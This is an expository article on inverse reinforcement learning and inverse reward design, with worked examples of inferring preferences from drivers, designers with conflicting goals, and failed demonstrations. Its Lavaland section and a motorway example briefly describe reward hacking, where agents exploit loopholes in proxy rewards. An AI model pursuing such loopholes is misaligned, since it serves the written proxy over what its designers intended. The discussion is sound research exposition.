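# Inverse reward design and learning preferences from several agents with different goals

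## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, and what several agents change

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a stated goal and searches for behaviour that achieves it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) suggested using IRL to learn a skill from an expert's behaviour and to find out what a natural system is optimising. Economists use an older version of the same idea, called revealed preference, to infer tastes from purchases. Inverse reward design (IRD) is a more recent variant that aims to recover the goal a designer meant from the goal the designer wrote down for a machine.

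Most of this work assumes one agent, or several agents who want the same thing. But the members of households, markets and engineering teams want different, sometimes opposite, things, and an outsider often cannot tell which member did what. Not knowing who took each action can hinder the inference of preferences more than the conflicting goals do.

### From choices to rewards

Suppose Ruth and Omar share a car and drive home from the same town on different evenings. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the junction the car has reached and the time of day. An action is a turn at that junction. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, Ruth might take the coast road four times in five before sunset and never after dark. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions on one trip. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action,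 perhaps minus one for every minute of driving and plus five for a view of the sea. It represents what Ruth wants in a form that allows calculation, without assuming that she has these numbers in her head.

A turn matters mostly for where it leads, so the calculation also needs the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on, usually written Q(s, a). In this total, each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it is delayed. A dull slip road can have a high Q if it leads to the sea.

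Something must then connect values to choices. If the analyst assumes that Ruth always takes the best action, a single lapse on her part rules out reward functions that fit everything else she did. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed softmax choice instead, under which better actions are merely more likely:

P(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s, a) / T) ÷ [the sum of exp(Q(s, b) / T) over all available actions b]

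Here R is the reward function that determines Q, and T is the temperature, which measures how random the choices are. The agent almost always takes the best action when T is near zero, and picks among the actions almost evenly when T is very high. With two actions, the probability of choosing the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the first action's value minus the second's, so the values affect the choice only through their difference.

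Notation varies. Ramachandran and Amir multiply by α = 1/T, which they describe as confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. Game theorists often write λ for 1/T and call it precision, but some authors use λ for the temperature T, so a large λ can mean either a careful agent or an erratic one, depending on the paper.

Bayes' theorem turns the choice model around. Starting from a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before any observation, the probability after observing state–action pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on is

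P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Suppose the coast road is worth either 1 more to Ruth than the motorway or 1 less, and these two candidates are equally likely at first. At temperature 1, each evening on the coast road multiplies the odds of "1 more" by e, about 2.7, and each evening on the motorway divides them by e. After four evenings on the coast road and one on the motorway, the odds are e³, roughly 20 to 1, which is a probability of 95%.

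The simple product in this formula is valid only if Ruth's policy stays the same over time and does not react to earlier events. Her choices are then independent of each other, given her reward function. The data can therefore consist of scattered state–action pairs from different moments, which *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists among the advantages of the Bayesian method. With only one driver, a shuffled set of turns is as useful as a set of complete tracks, but this is no longer true once a second driver uses the car.

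Bayesian work still usually assumes softmax choice; *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adopts it as the standard model. The closely related maximum causal entropy IRL treats the agent as if it earned a bonus for randomising. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) described this as the most popular version of IRL at the time and noted that it had scaled to large problems, while Bayesian IRL had not.

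*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds* cites several studies in which softmax models predicted human actions well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are more doubtful. People discount delayed rewards differently from the standard formula, and they care about risk, which most IRL models ignore. Skalse and Abate expect every model of human choice to be somewhat wrong, and they study how large the error can be before the inferred reward is badly wrong.

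### What one agent's behaviour leaves open

Even an endless record of Ruth's driving would not determine her reward function completely. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, hers included. Less trivially, doubling every reward leaves the best route where it was. So does adding a constant to every step, provided that her choices do not affect how many steps there are. (On trips that end, a bonus per step would favour the long way round.)

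Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a larger family of harmless changes, now known as potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. After discounting, Ruth loses on leaving a junction what she gained on entering it, so over a long drive the additions cancel, apart from −Φ at the starting point. That remainder is the same whichever way she turns, so it cannot affect her choice. They also proved that no other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

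How much of the reward function remains undetermined depends on the kind of behaviour observed, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed for several kinds in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Perfect behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much. Softmax choices at a known temperature also show by how much, because errors that lose more reward are less frequent, and this fixes the scale. Potential shaping still leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as does moving reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the average. If the coast road is jammed on half of all evenings, a reward of −4 in a jam and 0 otherwise predicts the same choices as −2 every time. This ambiguity does no harm while the roads stay the same, but a reward function learned on one road network can be badly wrong on another.

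If the temperature is unknown, the scale again cannot be determined, since a difference of 2 at temperature 1 and a difference of 4 at temperature 2 produce identical probabilities. This hardly matters for one driver, but with two, no one can tell from any amount of driving whether Ruth cares more about the coast road than Omar cares about the motorway, unless the analyst knows both temperatures or assumes they are equal.

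A researcher can keep every reward function that fits the observed behaviour instead of choosing one. These functions form the feasible set. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines this set for an optimal agent as every reward function under which the agent's expected total reward equals the highest that any policy could achieve. For an imperfect agent, the shortfall from that maximum must lie within a stated range. The true reward function is in the set, but the behaviour gives no reason to prefer one member to another. Lazzati and colleagues also proved that one cannot learn the set efficiently when the number of states is very large. They proposed a graded measure instead, in which a reward function fits better if the agent's shortfall under it is smaller.

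More agents can shrink the feasible set of reward functions if they want the same thing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit ε on how far it falls short of the best. They find the reward functions under which each demonstrator's shortfall is at most its ε, then keep only those that fit every demonstrator. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the remaining set, and strictly narrows it when the new demonstrator visits enough new situations relative to its ε. Kim and colleagues also constructed cases in which methods that fit a single reward function by likelihood or by ranking stay a fixed distance from the truth, while the possible error of the intersection becomes arbitrarily small.

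However, Ruth and Omar have different goals, so intersecting their sets gives the wrong answer. Suppose neither of them ever errs. Ruth always takes the coast road, so its advantage d must be zero or more, while Omar always takes the motorway, so d must be zero or less. The only value in both sets is d = 0, which means complete indifference and describes neither of them. An analyst could keep Ruth's true preference in the set by giving Omar a large enough ε, but that would mistake his opposite goal for poor planning.

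### When one agent's choice affects another

Ruth and Omar have opposite tastes, but they drive on different evenings, so neither one's route affects the other. If it did, they would be in a game. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) uses a version in which several players share one state, each picks an action, and the next state depends on all the actions together. Each player has a separate reward function, which may also depend on the others' actions. A two-player game is zero-sum if the two rewards add up to zero in every state and for every pair of actions, so one player gains exactly what the other loses.

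In a game, an agent's best action depends on what the other players do, so "optimal" has no fixed meaning. The usual replacement is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Seeing agents play an equilibrium is weak evidence about their rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. An observer who sees both hunting stag learns only that neither would do better by switching to hare while the other kept hunting stag. The reward for both hunting hare could be anything. One of their feasible examples sets it at −10 for each player, which makes the game very different from the original.

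Softmax choice helps here too. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) combined it with game theory in the quantal response equilibrium (QRE). In a QRE, every player makes softmax choices in response to the others' actual choice probabilities, which reflect their errors.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain the idea with a congested location, and a softmax version of their example shows how it affects inference. Two commuters each choose between a tunnel and a bridge. The bridge is worth 0.5 to either of them. The tunnel is worth 2 when empty and 1 when the other commuter is in it. If each takes the tunnel with probability p, its expected value is 2 − p, and the softmax formula at temperature 1 gives the probability of choosing it as 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.5 − p))). In equilibrium this equals p, so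 p is about 0.69. Someone who watched one commuter and ignored the other would infer from the 69% that the tunnel is worth 0.8 more than the bridge. An empty tunnel is worth 1.5 more, but the chance of meeting the other commuter there lowers its expected value by about 0.7.

To infer rewards from a game, one has to know or estimate how everybody plays. Even then, one can infer from a player's choices only that player's reward averaged over what the others do. In Freihaut and Ramponi's stag hunt, the rewards are 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare, and 0 each if they differ. With the hunters at temperatures 2 and 1, where a lower temperature means more careful play, they choose stag 78% and 89% of the time. From those frequencies, the temperatures and the assumption that the rewards are symmetric, one can work out that stag beats hare by about 3 when the other hunts stag, and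 that hare beats stag by about 1 when the other hunts hare. The four rewards remain unknown. Working out even these two differences depends on the hunters having different temperatures. If they had the same temperature and played alike, their choices would give only one equation for the two differences.

Freihaut and Ramponi assume the equilibrium is unique, so they don't need to determine which equilibrium the players have reached. This assumption is safe only when choices are random enough. With both temperatures at 0.2, the same stag hunt has one quantal response equilibrium in which the hunters nearly always choose stag and another in which each chooses it less than 1% of the time.

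### Who did what

Attribution is the assignment of each observed action to the agent that produced it. We have assumed so far that it is known. In the example of Ruth and Omar's shared car, there are four possible states of knowledge.

If each driver starts the car with a personal key, every turn in the log has a name attached, and the one-agent formula applies to each driver separately. If the tracker stores whole trips but no names, the trajectories are unlabelled, so the analyst knows that all the turns on a trip belong to one person but not which person. A roadside counter that logs left and right turns at one junction yields single actions with no link between them. If the only evidence is the monthly fuel bill, the analyst sees only the group's total result, not the individual turns.

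Mathematically, each loss of information replaces a known driver with a sum over possible drivers. Let w be the share of trips that Ruth makes. The probability of an unlabelled trajectory is

w × (product of Ruth's probabilities for all its turns) + (1 − w) × (product of Omar's)

which is the form of a mixture model. With unlinked actions the same weighted sum applies to each turn separately, so nothing in the formula keeps one person at the wheel from one turn to the next. For a total, the sum runs over every combination of individual actions that would have produced it.

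The coast road is worth 2 more than the motorway to Ruth and 2 less to Omar. Both choose at temperature 1 and drive equally often. Ruth takes the coast road on 88% of her evenings, since 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, and Omar takes it on 12% of his. When their evenings are pooled, the coast road's share is 50%, so the logarithm of the odds, which recovers the difference in reward at temperature 1, is 0. An analyst who fits one reward function to the pooled data concludes that the driver has no preference between the roads, although both Ruth and Omar have one.

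This was long the normal approach. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that algorithms at the time fitted a single reward function to the entire set of observations. More data would not help in this case, because pooling a million evenings would give the same answer of zero with greater confidence.

Pooling also does not reliably produce an average of what people want. If Omar were indifferent, with a difference of 0, the pooled share would be 69% and the inferred difference 0.8, although the average of 2 and 0 is 1. The result also depends on how often each person drives. If Omar had his original preference and Ruth drove three evenings for every one of his, the inferred difference would again be 0.8.

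Partial errors in attribution cause the same problem to a lesser degree. The table shows the effect when a given share of the evenings in Ruth's file are really Omar's and the analyst does not know it. The last column shows the effect for a pair with stronger tastes, +4 and −4.

| Share of Ruth's file that is really Omar's | Coast road in Ruth's file (true difference 2) | Inferred difference (true value 2) | Inferred difference (true value 4) |
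|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 69% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Misfiling distorts estimates of strong preferences most. If one evening in ten is misfiled, the coast road can never exceed 90% of Ruth's file, so the inferred difference can never exceed 2.2, however strongly she prefers that road. An analyst who knows the error rate m can correct for this by subtracting m from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2m. For the 10% row, this turns 80.5% back into 88%. At m = 50% the divisor is zero, so the true share can't be recovered.

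Knowing which actions came from the same agent can provide much of the information that names would. Suppose that every trip includes two such choices. Ruth and Omar are each fairly consistent, so the two choices on a trip agree 79% of the time, against 50% for a single driver who does not care. The share of coast-road turns is one half in both cases, but the higher agreement shows that the drivers have different tastes. With ten choices per trip, the analyst can separate the drivers almost completely, because fewer than one trip in 250 would have five or more turns against the driver's own taste. The analyst would then know that one driver loves the coast and the other avoids it, but not which of them is Ruth. If a roadside counter logged the same turns without linking them by trip, its 50% would fit these two drivers, two drivers with much stronger opposite tastes, or one driver who does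 not care.

A total can be more useful than a set of unlinked actions if it covers a small group and is reported often. Suppose Ruth and Omar each drive once a day, choosing their routes independently, and the analyst sees only how many of the day's two trips went by the coast. That number is exactly one on 79% of days, compared with 50% for two indifferent drivers. A single total for the whole year would show about half the trips going by the coast in either case.

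If each choice is labelled with the correct driver's name and the analyst knows that the two want opposite things, Omar's choices also help to estimate Ruth's reward function. When his difference is always the negative of hers, he is as likely to take the motorway as she is to take the coast road, so his choices can be reversed and counted as evidence about her. A hundred of Ruth's evenings give an estimate of her difference with a standard error of about 0.31, and adding a hundred of Omar's reduces it to 0.22. But if Omar actually shared Ruth's taste for the coast, reversing his choices would turn his 88% into 12%, and the combined estimate would again be zero. The analyst can use the names to check for this beforehand by estimating each driver's preference separately.

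## Inverse reward design: reward functions written by one designer or by several who disagree

Engineers who program a robot often leave clearer evidence of what they want than Ruth and Omar left in their car's log. They write down a reward function, and the project's records usually show who wrote it. Researchers call this function a proxy reward because it is rarely exactly what its author wants, since nobody can foresee every situation the robot will meet.

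*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the proxy as evidence about the intended reward, much as IRL uses behaviour. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function that works on maps of dirt and grass. She never thinks of lava, so her function gives driving over it a reward she didn't choose. A robot that takes her function literally may drive through lava to save a few steps.

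### From the written reward to the intended one

In this model, the reward for a route is a weighted sum of features, which are counts of things such as grass cells crossed or targets reached. Alice intends some weights w, perhaps −1 for each grass cell, but the proxy weights she writes may differ from them.

Designers usually try out a reward function, watch what the robot does and adjust the numbers. The proxy they settle on should therefore produce good behaviour in the training environment, judged by the intended reward, even if it would produce terrible behaviour elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as a softmax choice among proxies:

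P(proxy | w) = exp(β × w·f) ÷ Z(w)

Here f is the robot's average feature counts when it plans with the proxy in the training environment, and w·f is the value of that behaviour under the intended weights. The inverse temperature β is large for a designer who rarely picks a poor proxy. The normalising constant Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each candidate w, as it did for Ruth's driving.

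The training map has no lava, so the lava count in f is zero and the lava weight doesn't affect w·f. Candidates with lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 therefore explain Alice's proxy equally well. The robot learns something about grass from the proxy, but its beliefs about lava don't change.

The normalising constant Z prevents a candidate reward function from being favoured merely because its values are all high. Suppose half of all possible proxies send the robot along a dirt path, the other half send it across a lawn, and β is 1. One candidate assigns 3 to the path and 1 to the lawn, while another assigns 10 to both. If Alice's proxy sends the robot along the path, the exponential alone is e⁷, or about 1,100, times as large under the second candidate. After dividing by Z, the probability that Alice would write a proxy that leads to the path is 88% under the first candidate and only 50% under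 the second.

Z is expensive to compute, because every proxy in the sum requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One is to sample a limited number of proxies. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over the routes available on the training map:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·f) ÷ [the sum of exp(w·φ) over all routes]^β

where φ stands for the feature counts of each route. This is the formula for IRL from β demonstrations. With β = 5, the robot works out how it would behave on the training map if it followed Alice's proxy, then proceeds as if she had shown it five trips of that kind.

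### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest of the four versions, the robot could recognise lava, but nothing in training had given Alice a reason to set lava's weight correctly. Another version modelled reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward through a loophole. The robot had two sensors whose readings matched for every cell in training, but on the test maps one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target.

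The remaining versions had no lava feature. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one version, a linear regression fitted to 1,000 samples of these three familiar terrains predicted the values from the 50 numbers. In the other, a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the three terrains.

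The robots that used IRD avoided lava far better than the robots that took the proxy literally. The results for the regression version were much like those for the two simple versions. The classifier version was harder for every method, partly because the classifier had a good chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for the target.

A robot that is uncertain about lava may still enter it. If the robot assigns equal probability to lava having a weight of −10, 0 or +10, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises average reward will treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used risk-averse planning, in which the robot draws a set of candidate weights from its posterior and takes the route that does best under the worst of them. Picking the worst case separately at each step worked better than picking one for the whole route, because no single sampled candidate then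 had to give every terrain a low weight.

Worst-case planning also depends on the reference point, meaning the behaviour that is scored as zero under every candidate reward function. Given two actions, the robot will choose one that scores zero under every candidate unless the other is better under all of them. In a preliminary comparison, the average behaviour from training worked best as the reference point. This makes familiar routes the default, but it also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including, in the paper's example, a giant pot of gold. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) similarly plans against the worst reward function among those that correlate with the proxy.

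No human designers took part in the Lavaland experiments, and the proxies in the two simple versions were random. The experiments show that a robot can be careful about what a proxy leaves out, but they don't test whether engineers make the kind of errors the formula assumes.

### When the proxy fails in training too

IRD assumes that the proxy reward works well where the designer tried it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that this is false in the benchmarks they study. For instance, a designer who rewards high average speed on a motorway may get cars that block the on-ramps. A robot using IRD would treat the blocked ramps as evidence of what the designer wanted.

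Their method keeps the proxy and learns a correction to add to it. A person compares what the robot does under the current reward function with the behaviour of a reference policy, such as an older controller. When the person's preference contradicts the proxy, the method tends to lower the reward of the rejected behaviour and leave that of the preferred behaviour unchanged, on the assumption that most bad proxies reward something too highly. On these benchmarks, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward function from preferences alone, and needed substantially fewer comparisons. The preferences came from a simulated person whose choices followed the softmax rule.

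*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses the abbreviation IRD for a different process, in which a language model writes candidate reward functions as code, an agent trains on them, and the results guide the next attempt. This process selects reward functions that produce good results in training, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that human designers choose theirs the same way. The resulting reward function may therefore be as uninformative about lava as Alice's.

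Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information about the intended reward a fixed proxy must carry for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. Their lower bound is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer would have to list. The designer would have to list many because most will turn out to be unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest this could be millions or billions of terabytes. The proof relies on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others outside a known group of equivalent ones. Still, IRD can only show the robot where information is missing, and cannot supply information about lava that Alice never gave. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent should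 keep updating the proxy during use, partly by asking the designer.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) had already built such questions into the method. Its program presents the designer with a small set of reward functions to choose from, selected to be as informative as possible. The program learns from the designer's choices how they rank second-best behaviours, as well as which behaviour is best.

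### Several reward functions with one goal behind them

A designer can also supply more information by writing several proxies. Tuning one reward function for many environments is frustrating, since a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward function for each environment. They then combine the results by multiplying the IRD likelihoods:

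P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy 1 | w, environment 1) × P(proxy 2 | w, environment 2) × …

The product is valid if one intended reward lies behind all the proxies and the designer's errors in different environments are independent.

Ratner and colleagues ran two main user studies. Thirty people designed rewards for a robot on a grid, with five training environments, and 60 people did so for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a table and a vase. All participants tried both separate and joint design, adjusting the weights with sliders. Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time on average, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. It also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. Part of the gain could have come from the inference rather than the separate designs, so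 Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to the jointly designed rewards. Separate design still had significantly lower regret.

Follow-up studies on the grid found smaller average reductions, of 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. Separate design helped most when an environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. Both methods were easy with two types, and with all five the designer had to balance every type at once under either method. The saving in time was clear with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

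In these studies, the experimenters showed participants the route that a hidden reward function produced and asked them to reproduce it, rather than letting them choose their own goals. This let the experimenters measure regret exactly, but it also guaranteed that a single true reward lay behind every proxy.

### Two designers and a lawn

Suppose two people each write a proxy reward function for a household robot that carries parcels to a shed. Mei is tired of mud on the carpets, so she would rather the robot cross the lawn than take the dirt path. Jonas looks after the lawn and wants the robot to stay off it. Both give the same large reward for reaching the shed.

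The two routes are equally long and both reach the shed, so the shed's weight cancels out. The lawn route crosses two cells of grass and the dirt route crosses none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that adding a constant to a feature everywhere does not change the inference, so we can subtract 1 from each route's grass count and score the lawn route +1 and the dirt route −1. Mei gives grass a weight of +1 and Jonas gives it −1. At temperature 1, a robot with Mei's proxy crosses the lawn on 88% of its trips, for an average grass score of +0.76. A robot with Jonas's proxy crosses it on 12%, for an average of −0.76.

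Now apply the approximation that treats a proxy as β demonstrations, with β = 5 for each designer and a flat prior on the grass weight w. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives

exp(5 × 0.76w) × exp(−5 × 0.76w) ÷ (eʷ + e⁻ʷ)¹⁰ = 1 ÷ (eʷ + e⁻ʷ)¹⁰

The two exponentials cancel, and what remains is largest at w = 0. A weight of 1, which is what Mei wrote, is about 76 times less likely than 0. Mei's proxy alone would make 1 the most likely value, about five times as likely as 0. But Jonas's proxy makes 1 almost 400 times less likely than 0, and when the two likelihoods are multiplied, the larger ratio determines which weight is more likely.

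So the robot becomes confident that grass hardly matters, although both designers care about it. The robot assigns a probability of more than 99% to a weight for grass between −1 and 1, and 87% to one between −0.5 and 0.5. It will take any shortcut across the lawn, though Jonas doesn't want it to, and it won't make even a small detour to avoid mud, though Mei would like it to. Adding designers makes this worse. With five people on each side, a weight of 0 would be more than two billion times as likely as a weight of 1.

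The shortcut for Z is not the cause. In the likelihood that Ratner and colleagues use, the robot always takes the best route for its proxy. If each route is best under half of all possible proxies, a weight of 1 is about 5,500 times less likely than a weight of 0 under this likelihood.

### Retreating to a broader distribution

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study this kind of conflict. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. One program infers from her words that she prefers toast, and another infers from her behaviour that she prefers cake. At least one program is confidently wrong, perhaps because Alice was trying to impress her friends or because she eats cake in moments of weakness. Whatever her true reward is, one of the likelihoods will be tiny, so their product is unreliable.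 Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to become less certain when this happens. They assume it can learn more later, and that until then it should do useful work without ruining its chances of doing what Alice wants.

They set out four requirements, or desiderata, for a distribution that combines two reward functions:

- It should include every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other. If errors strike features independently, the truth may be a mixture of this kind.
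- It should include the trade-offs in between. Suppose one source implies that Alice wants the fastest flight and the other that she wants the cheapest. She may really prefer a flight of middling price and length, and the robot should be able to ask about it.
- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, the distribution should lead to it too. A robot need not ask about using soap if both sources have it washing dishes with soap.
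- The behaviours that the two sources recommend should have about equal probability.

These requirements pull against each other. A robot that respects whatever its sources agree on will repeat any mistake they share.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviour instead of multiplying likelihoods. To produce one sample from the distribution, the program

1. draws a random share b between 0 and 1;
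2. simulates a set of trips, using the first proxy with probability b and the second otherwise;
3. uses maximum causal entropy IRL to find a single reward function that would produce the same average feature counts as the whole set.

It then repeats the procedure with a new b. For Mei and Jonas, a share near 1 gives a grass weight near +1, a share near 0 gives a weight near −1, and an even split gives 0. Krasheninnikov and colleagues drew b from a distribution that favours lopsided shares. With that distribution and long simulations, about 58% of the sampled weights would be above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 13% when the likelihoods are multiplied.

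The average is still 0, so a robot that maximised only average reward would treat grass the same way as before. The broader distribution matters only if the robot uses it to decide when to be careful or when to ask.

MIRD also limits the damage a wrong source can do. Krasheninnikov and colleagues proved that, under the true reward, no reward function in the distribution leads to worse behaviour than the worse of the two proxies does. A variant, MIRD-IF ("independent features"), simulates trips from every feature-by-feature mixture of the proxies. It covers more possibilities but loses that guarantee. The table compares the two methods with simpler ones.

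| Method | Includes every mixture of the sources' weights | Includes trade-offs in between | Keeps behaviour the sources agree on | Balances the two behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two reward functions | No | No | If they agree on the whole behaviour | No |
| Multiply Gaussian likelihoods | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | Not if they conflict on several features | Yes, feature by feature | Yes |
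| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | If every mixture leads to the same behaviour | Yes |

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried the methods in a small simulated kitchen, where a robot can irreversibly turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. The planner penalises any action that makes it harder to satisfy the reward functions in the distribution. In one test, the first source's reward function gave 3 for cake, the second's gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. The robot using MIRD made dough and stopped, which kept cake and toast possible. The robot using MIRD-IF left the flour unused, because one of the mixtures in its distribution rewarded only pasta. Which behaviour is better depends on whether Alice might actually want pasta.

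When both sources favoured cake, with rewards of about 0.1 and 1, every method made cake except the Gaussian one. Its distribution had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that cake has a negative reward. In another test, the second source valued toast at 1 and the first valued cake at anything from 0.01 to 0.7. Adding the reward functions always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favour the source with the larger reward, though they sometimes did nothing because the IRL step had given dough a negative reward.

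These results come from one toy environment, with five random seeds per test. MIRD also has to solve a complete IRL problem for every sample, which could require too much computation in a realistic setting.

### When neither designer is mistaken

MIRD represents uncertainty about which source is right. But if Mei really wants the robot on the grass and Jonas wants it off, there is no single true weight. Because each proxy is labeled with its designer, an analyst can run ordinary IRD on each one separately. The posterior for Mei's weight peaks at +1 and the one for Jonas's at −1, and they don't conflict because they describe different people.

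Asking more questions will not settle the disagreement between Mei and Jonas either. If Alice's sources conflict, she can say whether she wants cake, but Mei and Jonas will keep giving opposite answers. A robot that waits for the uncertainty to disappear may wait forever, and one that asks only Mei will serve only her. The people who rate chatbot answers create the same problem on a much larger scale.

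Someone still has to decide how much each person's wishes should count. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which suggests maximising a fixed weighted sum of the individual utility functions. If the weights are positive, the result is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would be better for one person without being worse for another. If Mei and Jonas count equally, their grass weights add up to 0, the same number that multiplying the likelihoods produced. This number is wrong as a belief about what either of them wants, but it may be a reasonable compromise between them.

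The proxies do not determine the weights in that sum. If Mei had written +2, she might care more about grass than Jonas does, or she might just use bigger numbers. To tell which, an analyst would need to know β for both designers, as with Ruth and Omar's temperatures.

MIRD can also miss good compromises. Suppose there is flour for only one dish, one person values cake at 3, another values toast at 3, and both value pasta at 2. Pasta has the highest total value, 4 compared with 3 for cake or toast, and gives both people something they value. But neither person's reward function would lead a careful robot to make pasta, so MIRD never simulates making it and never infers a reward function that favours it. Ignoring a dish that neither source recommends makes some sense when the sources are two accounts of Alice's wishes, but it excludes the best option when they are two people who have to share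 a meal.

The remedy therefore depends on whether a conflict comes from a mistake or from different goals, and one proxy from each designer isn't enough to tell which. It would help if each designer wrote separate proxies for several environments. If Mei writes the wrong sign 12% of the time and her slips are independent, she will get it wrong in all of three environments only about once in 600 attempts. A positive weight in all three would then be good evidence that she wants the robot on the lawn. But if she has misread the robot's map and thinks that "grass" means the dirt path, she will make the same error every time, and her proxies will look exactly like those of someone who disagrees with Jonas.

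## Failed demonstrations, and the difference between failing and wanting the opposite

Mei's proxies would be easier to interpret if someone had labelled the ones that went wrong. Records of behaviour often include such labels, such as a driving school's record of which parking attempts ended against the kerb or a factory's record of which products failed inspection. But a failure label can mean either that the agent missed its goal or that it was pursuing a different one. The right inference depends on which of these happened, and the label alone is rarely enough to tell.

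### Learning from successes and failures together

Early IRL methods learned only from successful demonstrations and filtered out failed ones as noise. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, built a method that uses both. It starts from maximum causal entropy IRL, which finds the most random policy whose average feature counts match those of the successful demonstrations. For each feature k, it then adds a term that favours policies unlike the failures:

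θₖ(mₖ − fₖ) − (c/2)θₖ²

Here mₖ is the policy's average count of the feature, fₖ is the average count in the failed demonstrations, and c is a constant that is small when failures should matter a lot. θₖ is a free variable in the program, and its best value is (mₖ − fₖ)/c, which makes the whole term equal to (mₖ − fₖ)²/(2c). The policy therefore scores higher the more it differs from the failures in either direction, and it tends to move further in whichever direction it already differs.

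Each feature's weight in the learned reward function is the sum of two parts. The program adjusts one part step by step until the policy matches the successful demonstrations. The other part is (mₖ − fₖ)/c, where mₖ is the feature's average under the current policy and fₖ is its average in the failed demonstrations. If the failed demonstrations average one collision per trip and the current policy averages 0.2, the second part of the collision weight is −0.8/c, which discourages collisions further. If the failed trips reached the target about as often as the successful ones, mₖ and fₖ are nearly equal for that feature, and the failures hardly affect its weight. A trip that went wrong in only one respect therefore has little effect on the other weights. Because the second part can jump between steps and make learning oscillate, Shiarlis and colleagues begin with a large c and lower it gradually.

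The first test of the method used a simulated robot that had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. One reward function generated the successes and another generated the failures. In the first scenario, the failure reward function rewarded hitting the obstacle. In the second, it rewarded both hitting the obstacle and reaching the target, so the failures included some good behaviour. In the third, the successes came from an agent that cared only about the target, so only the failures contained information about the obstacle. Over 20 runs of each scenario, the new method earned more of the success reward than ordinary IRL did. In the first scenario, failures from five starting points still helped when the successes came from 2,000 starting points.

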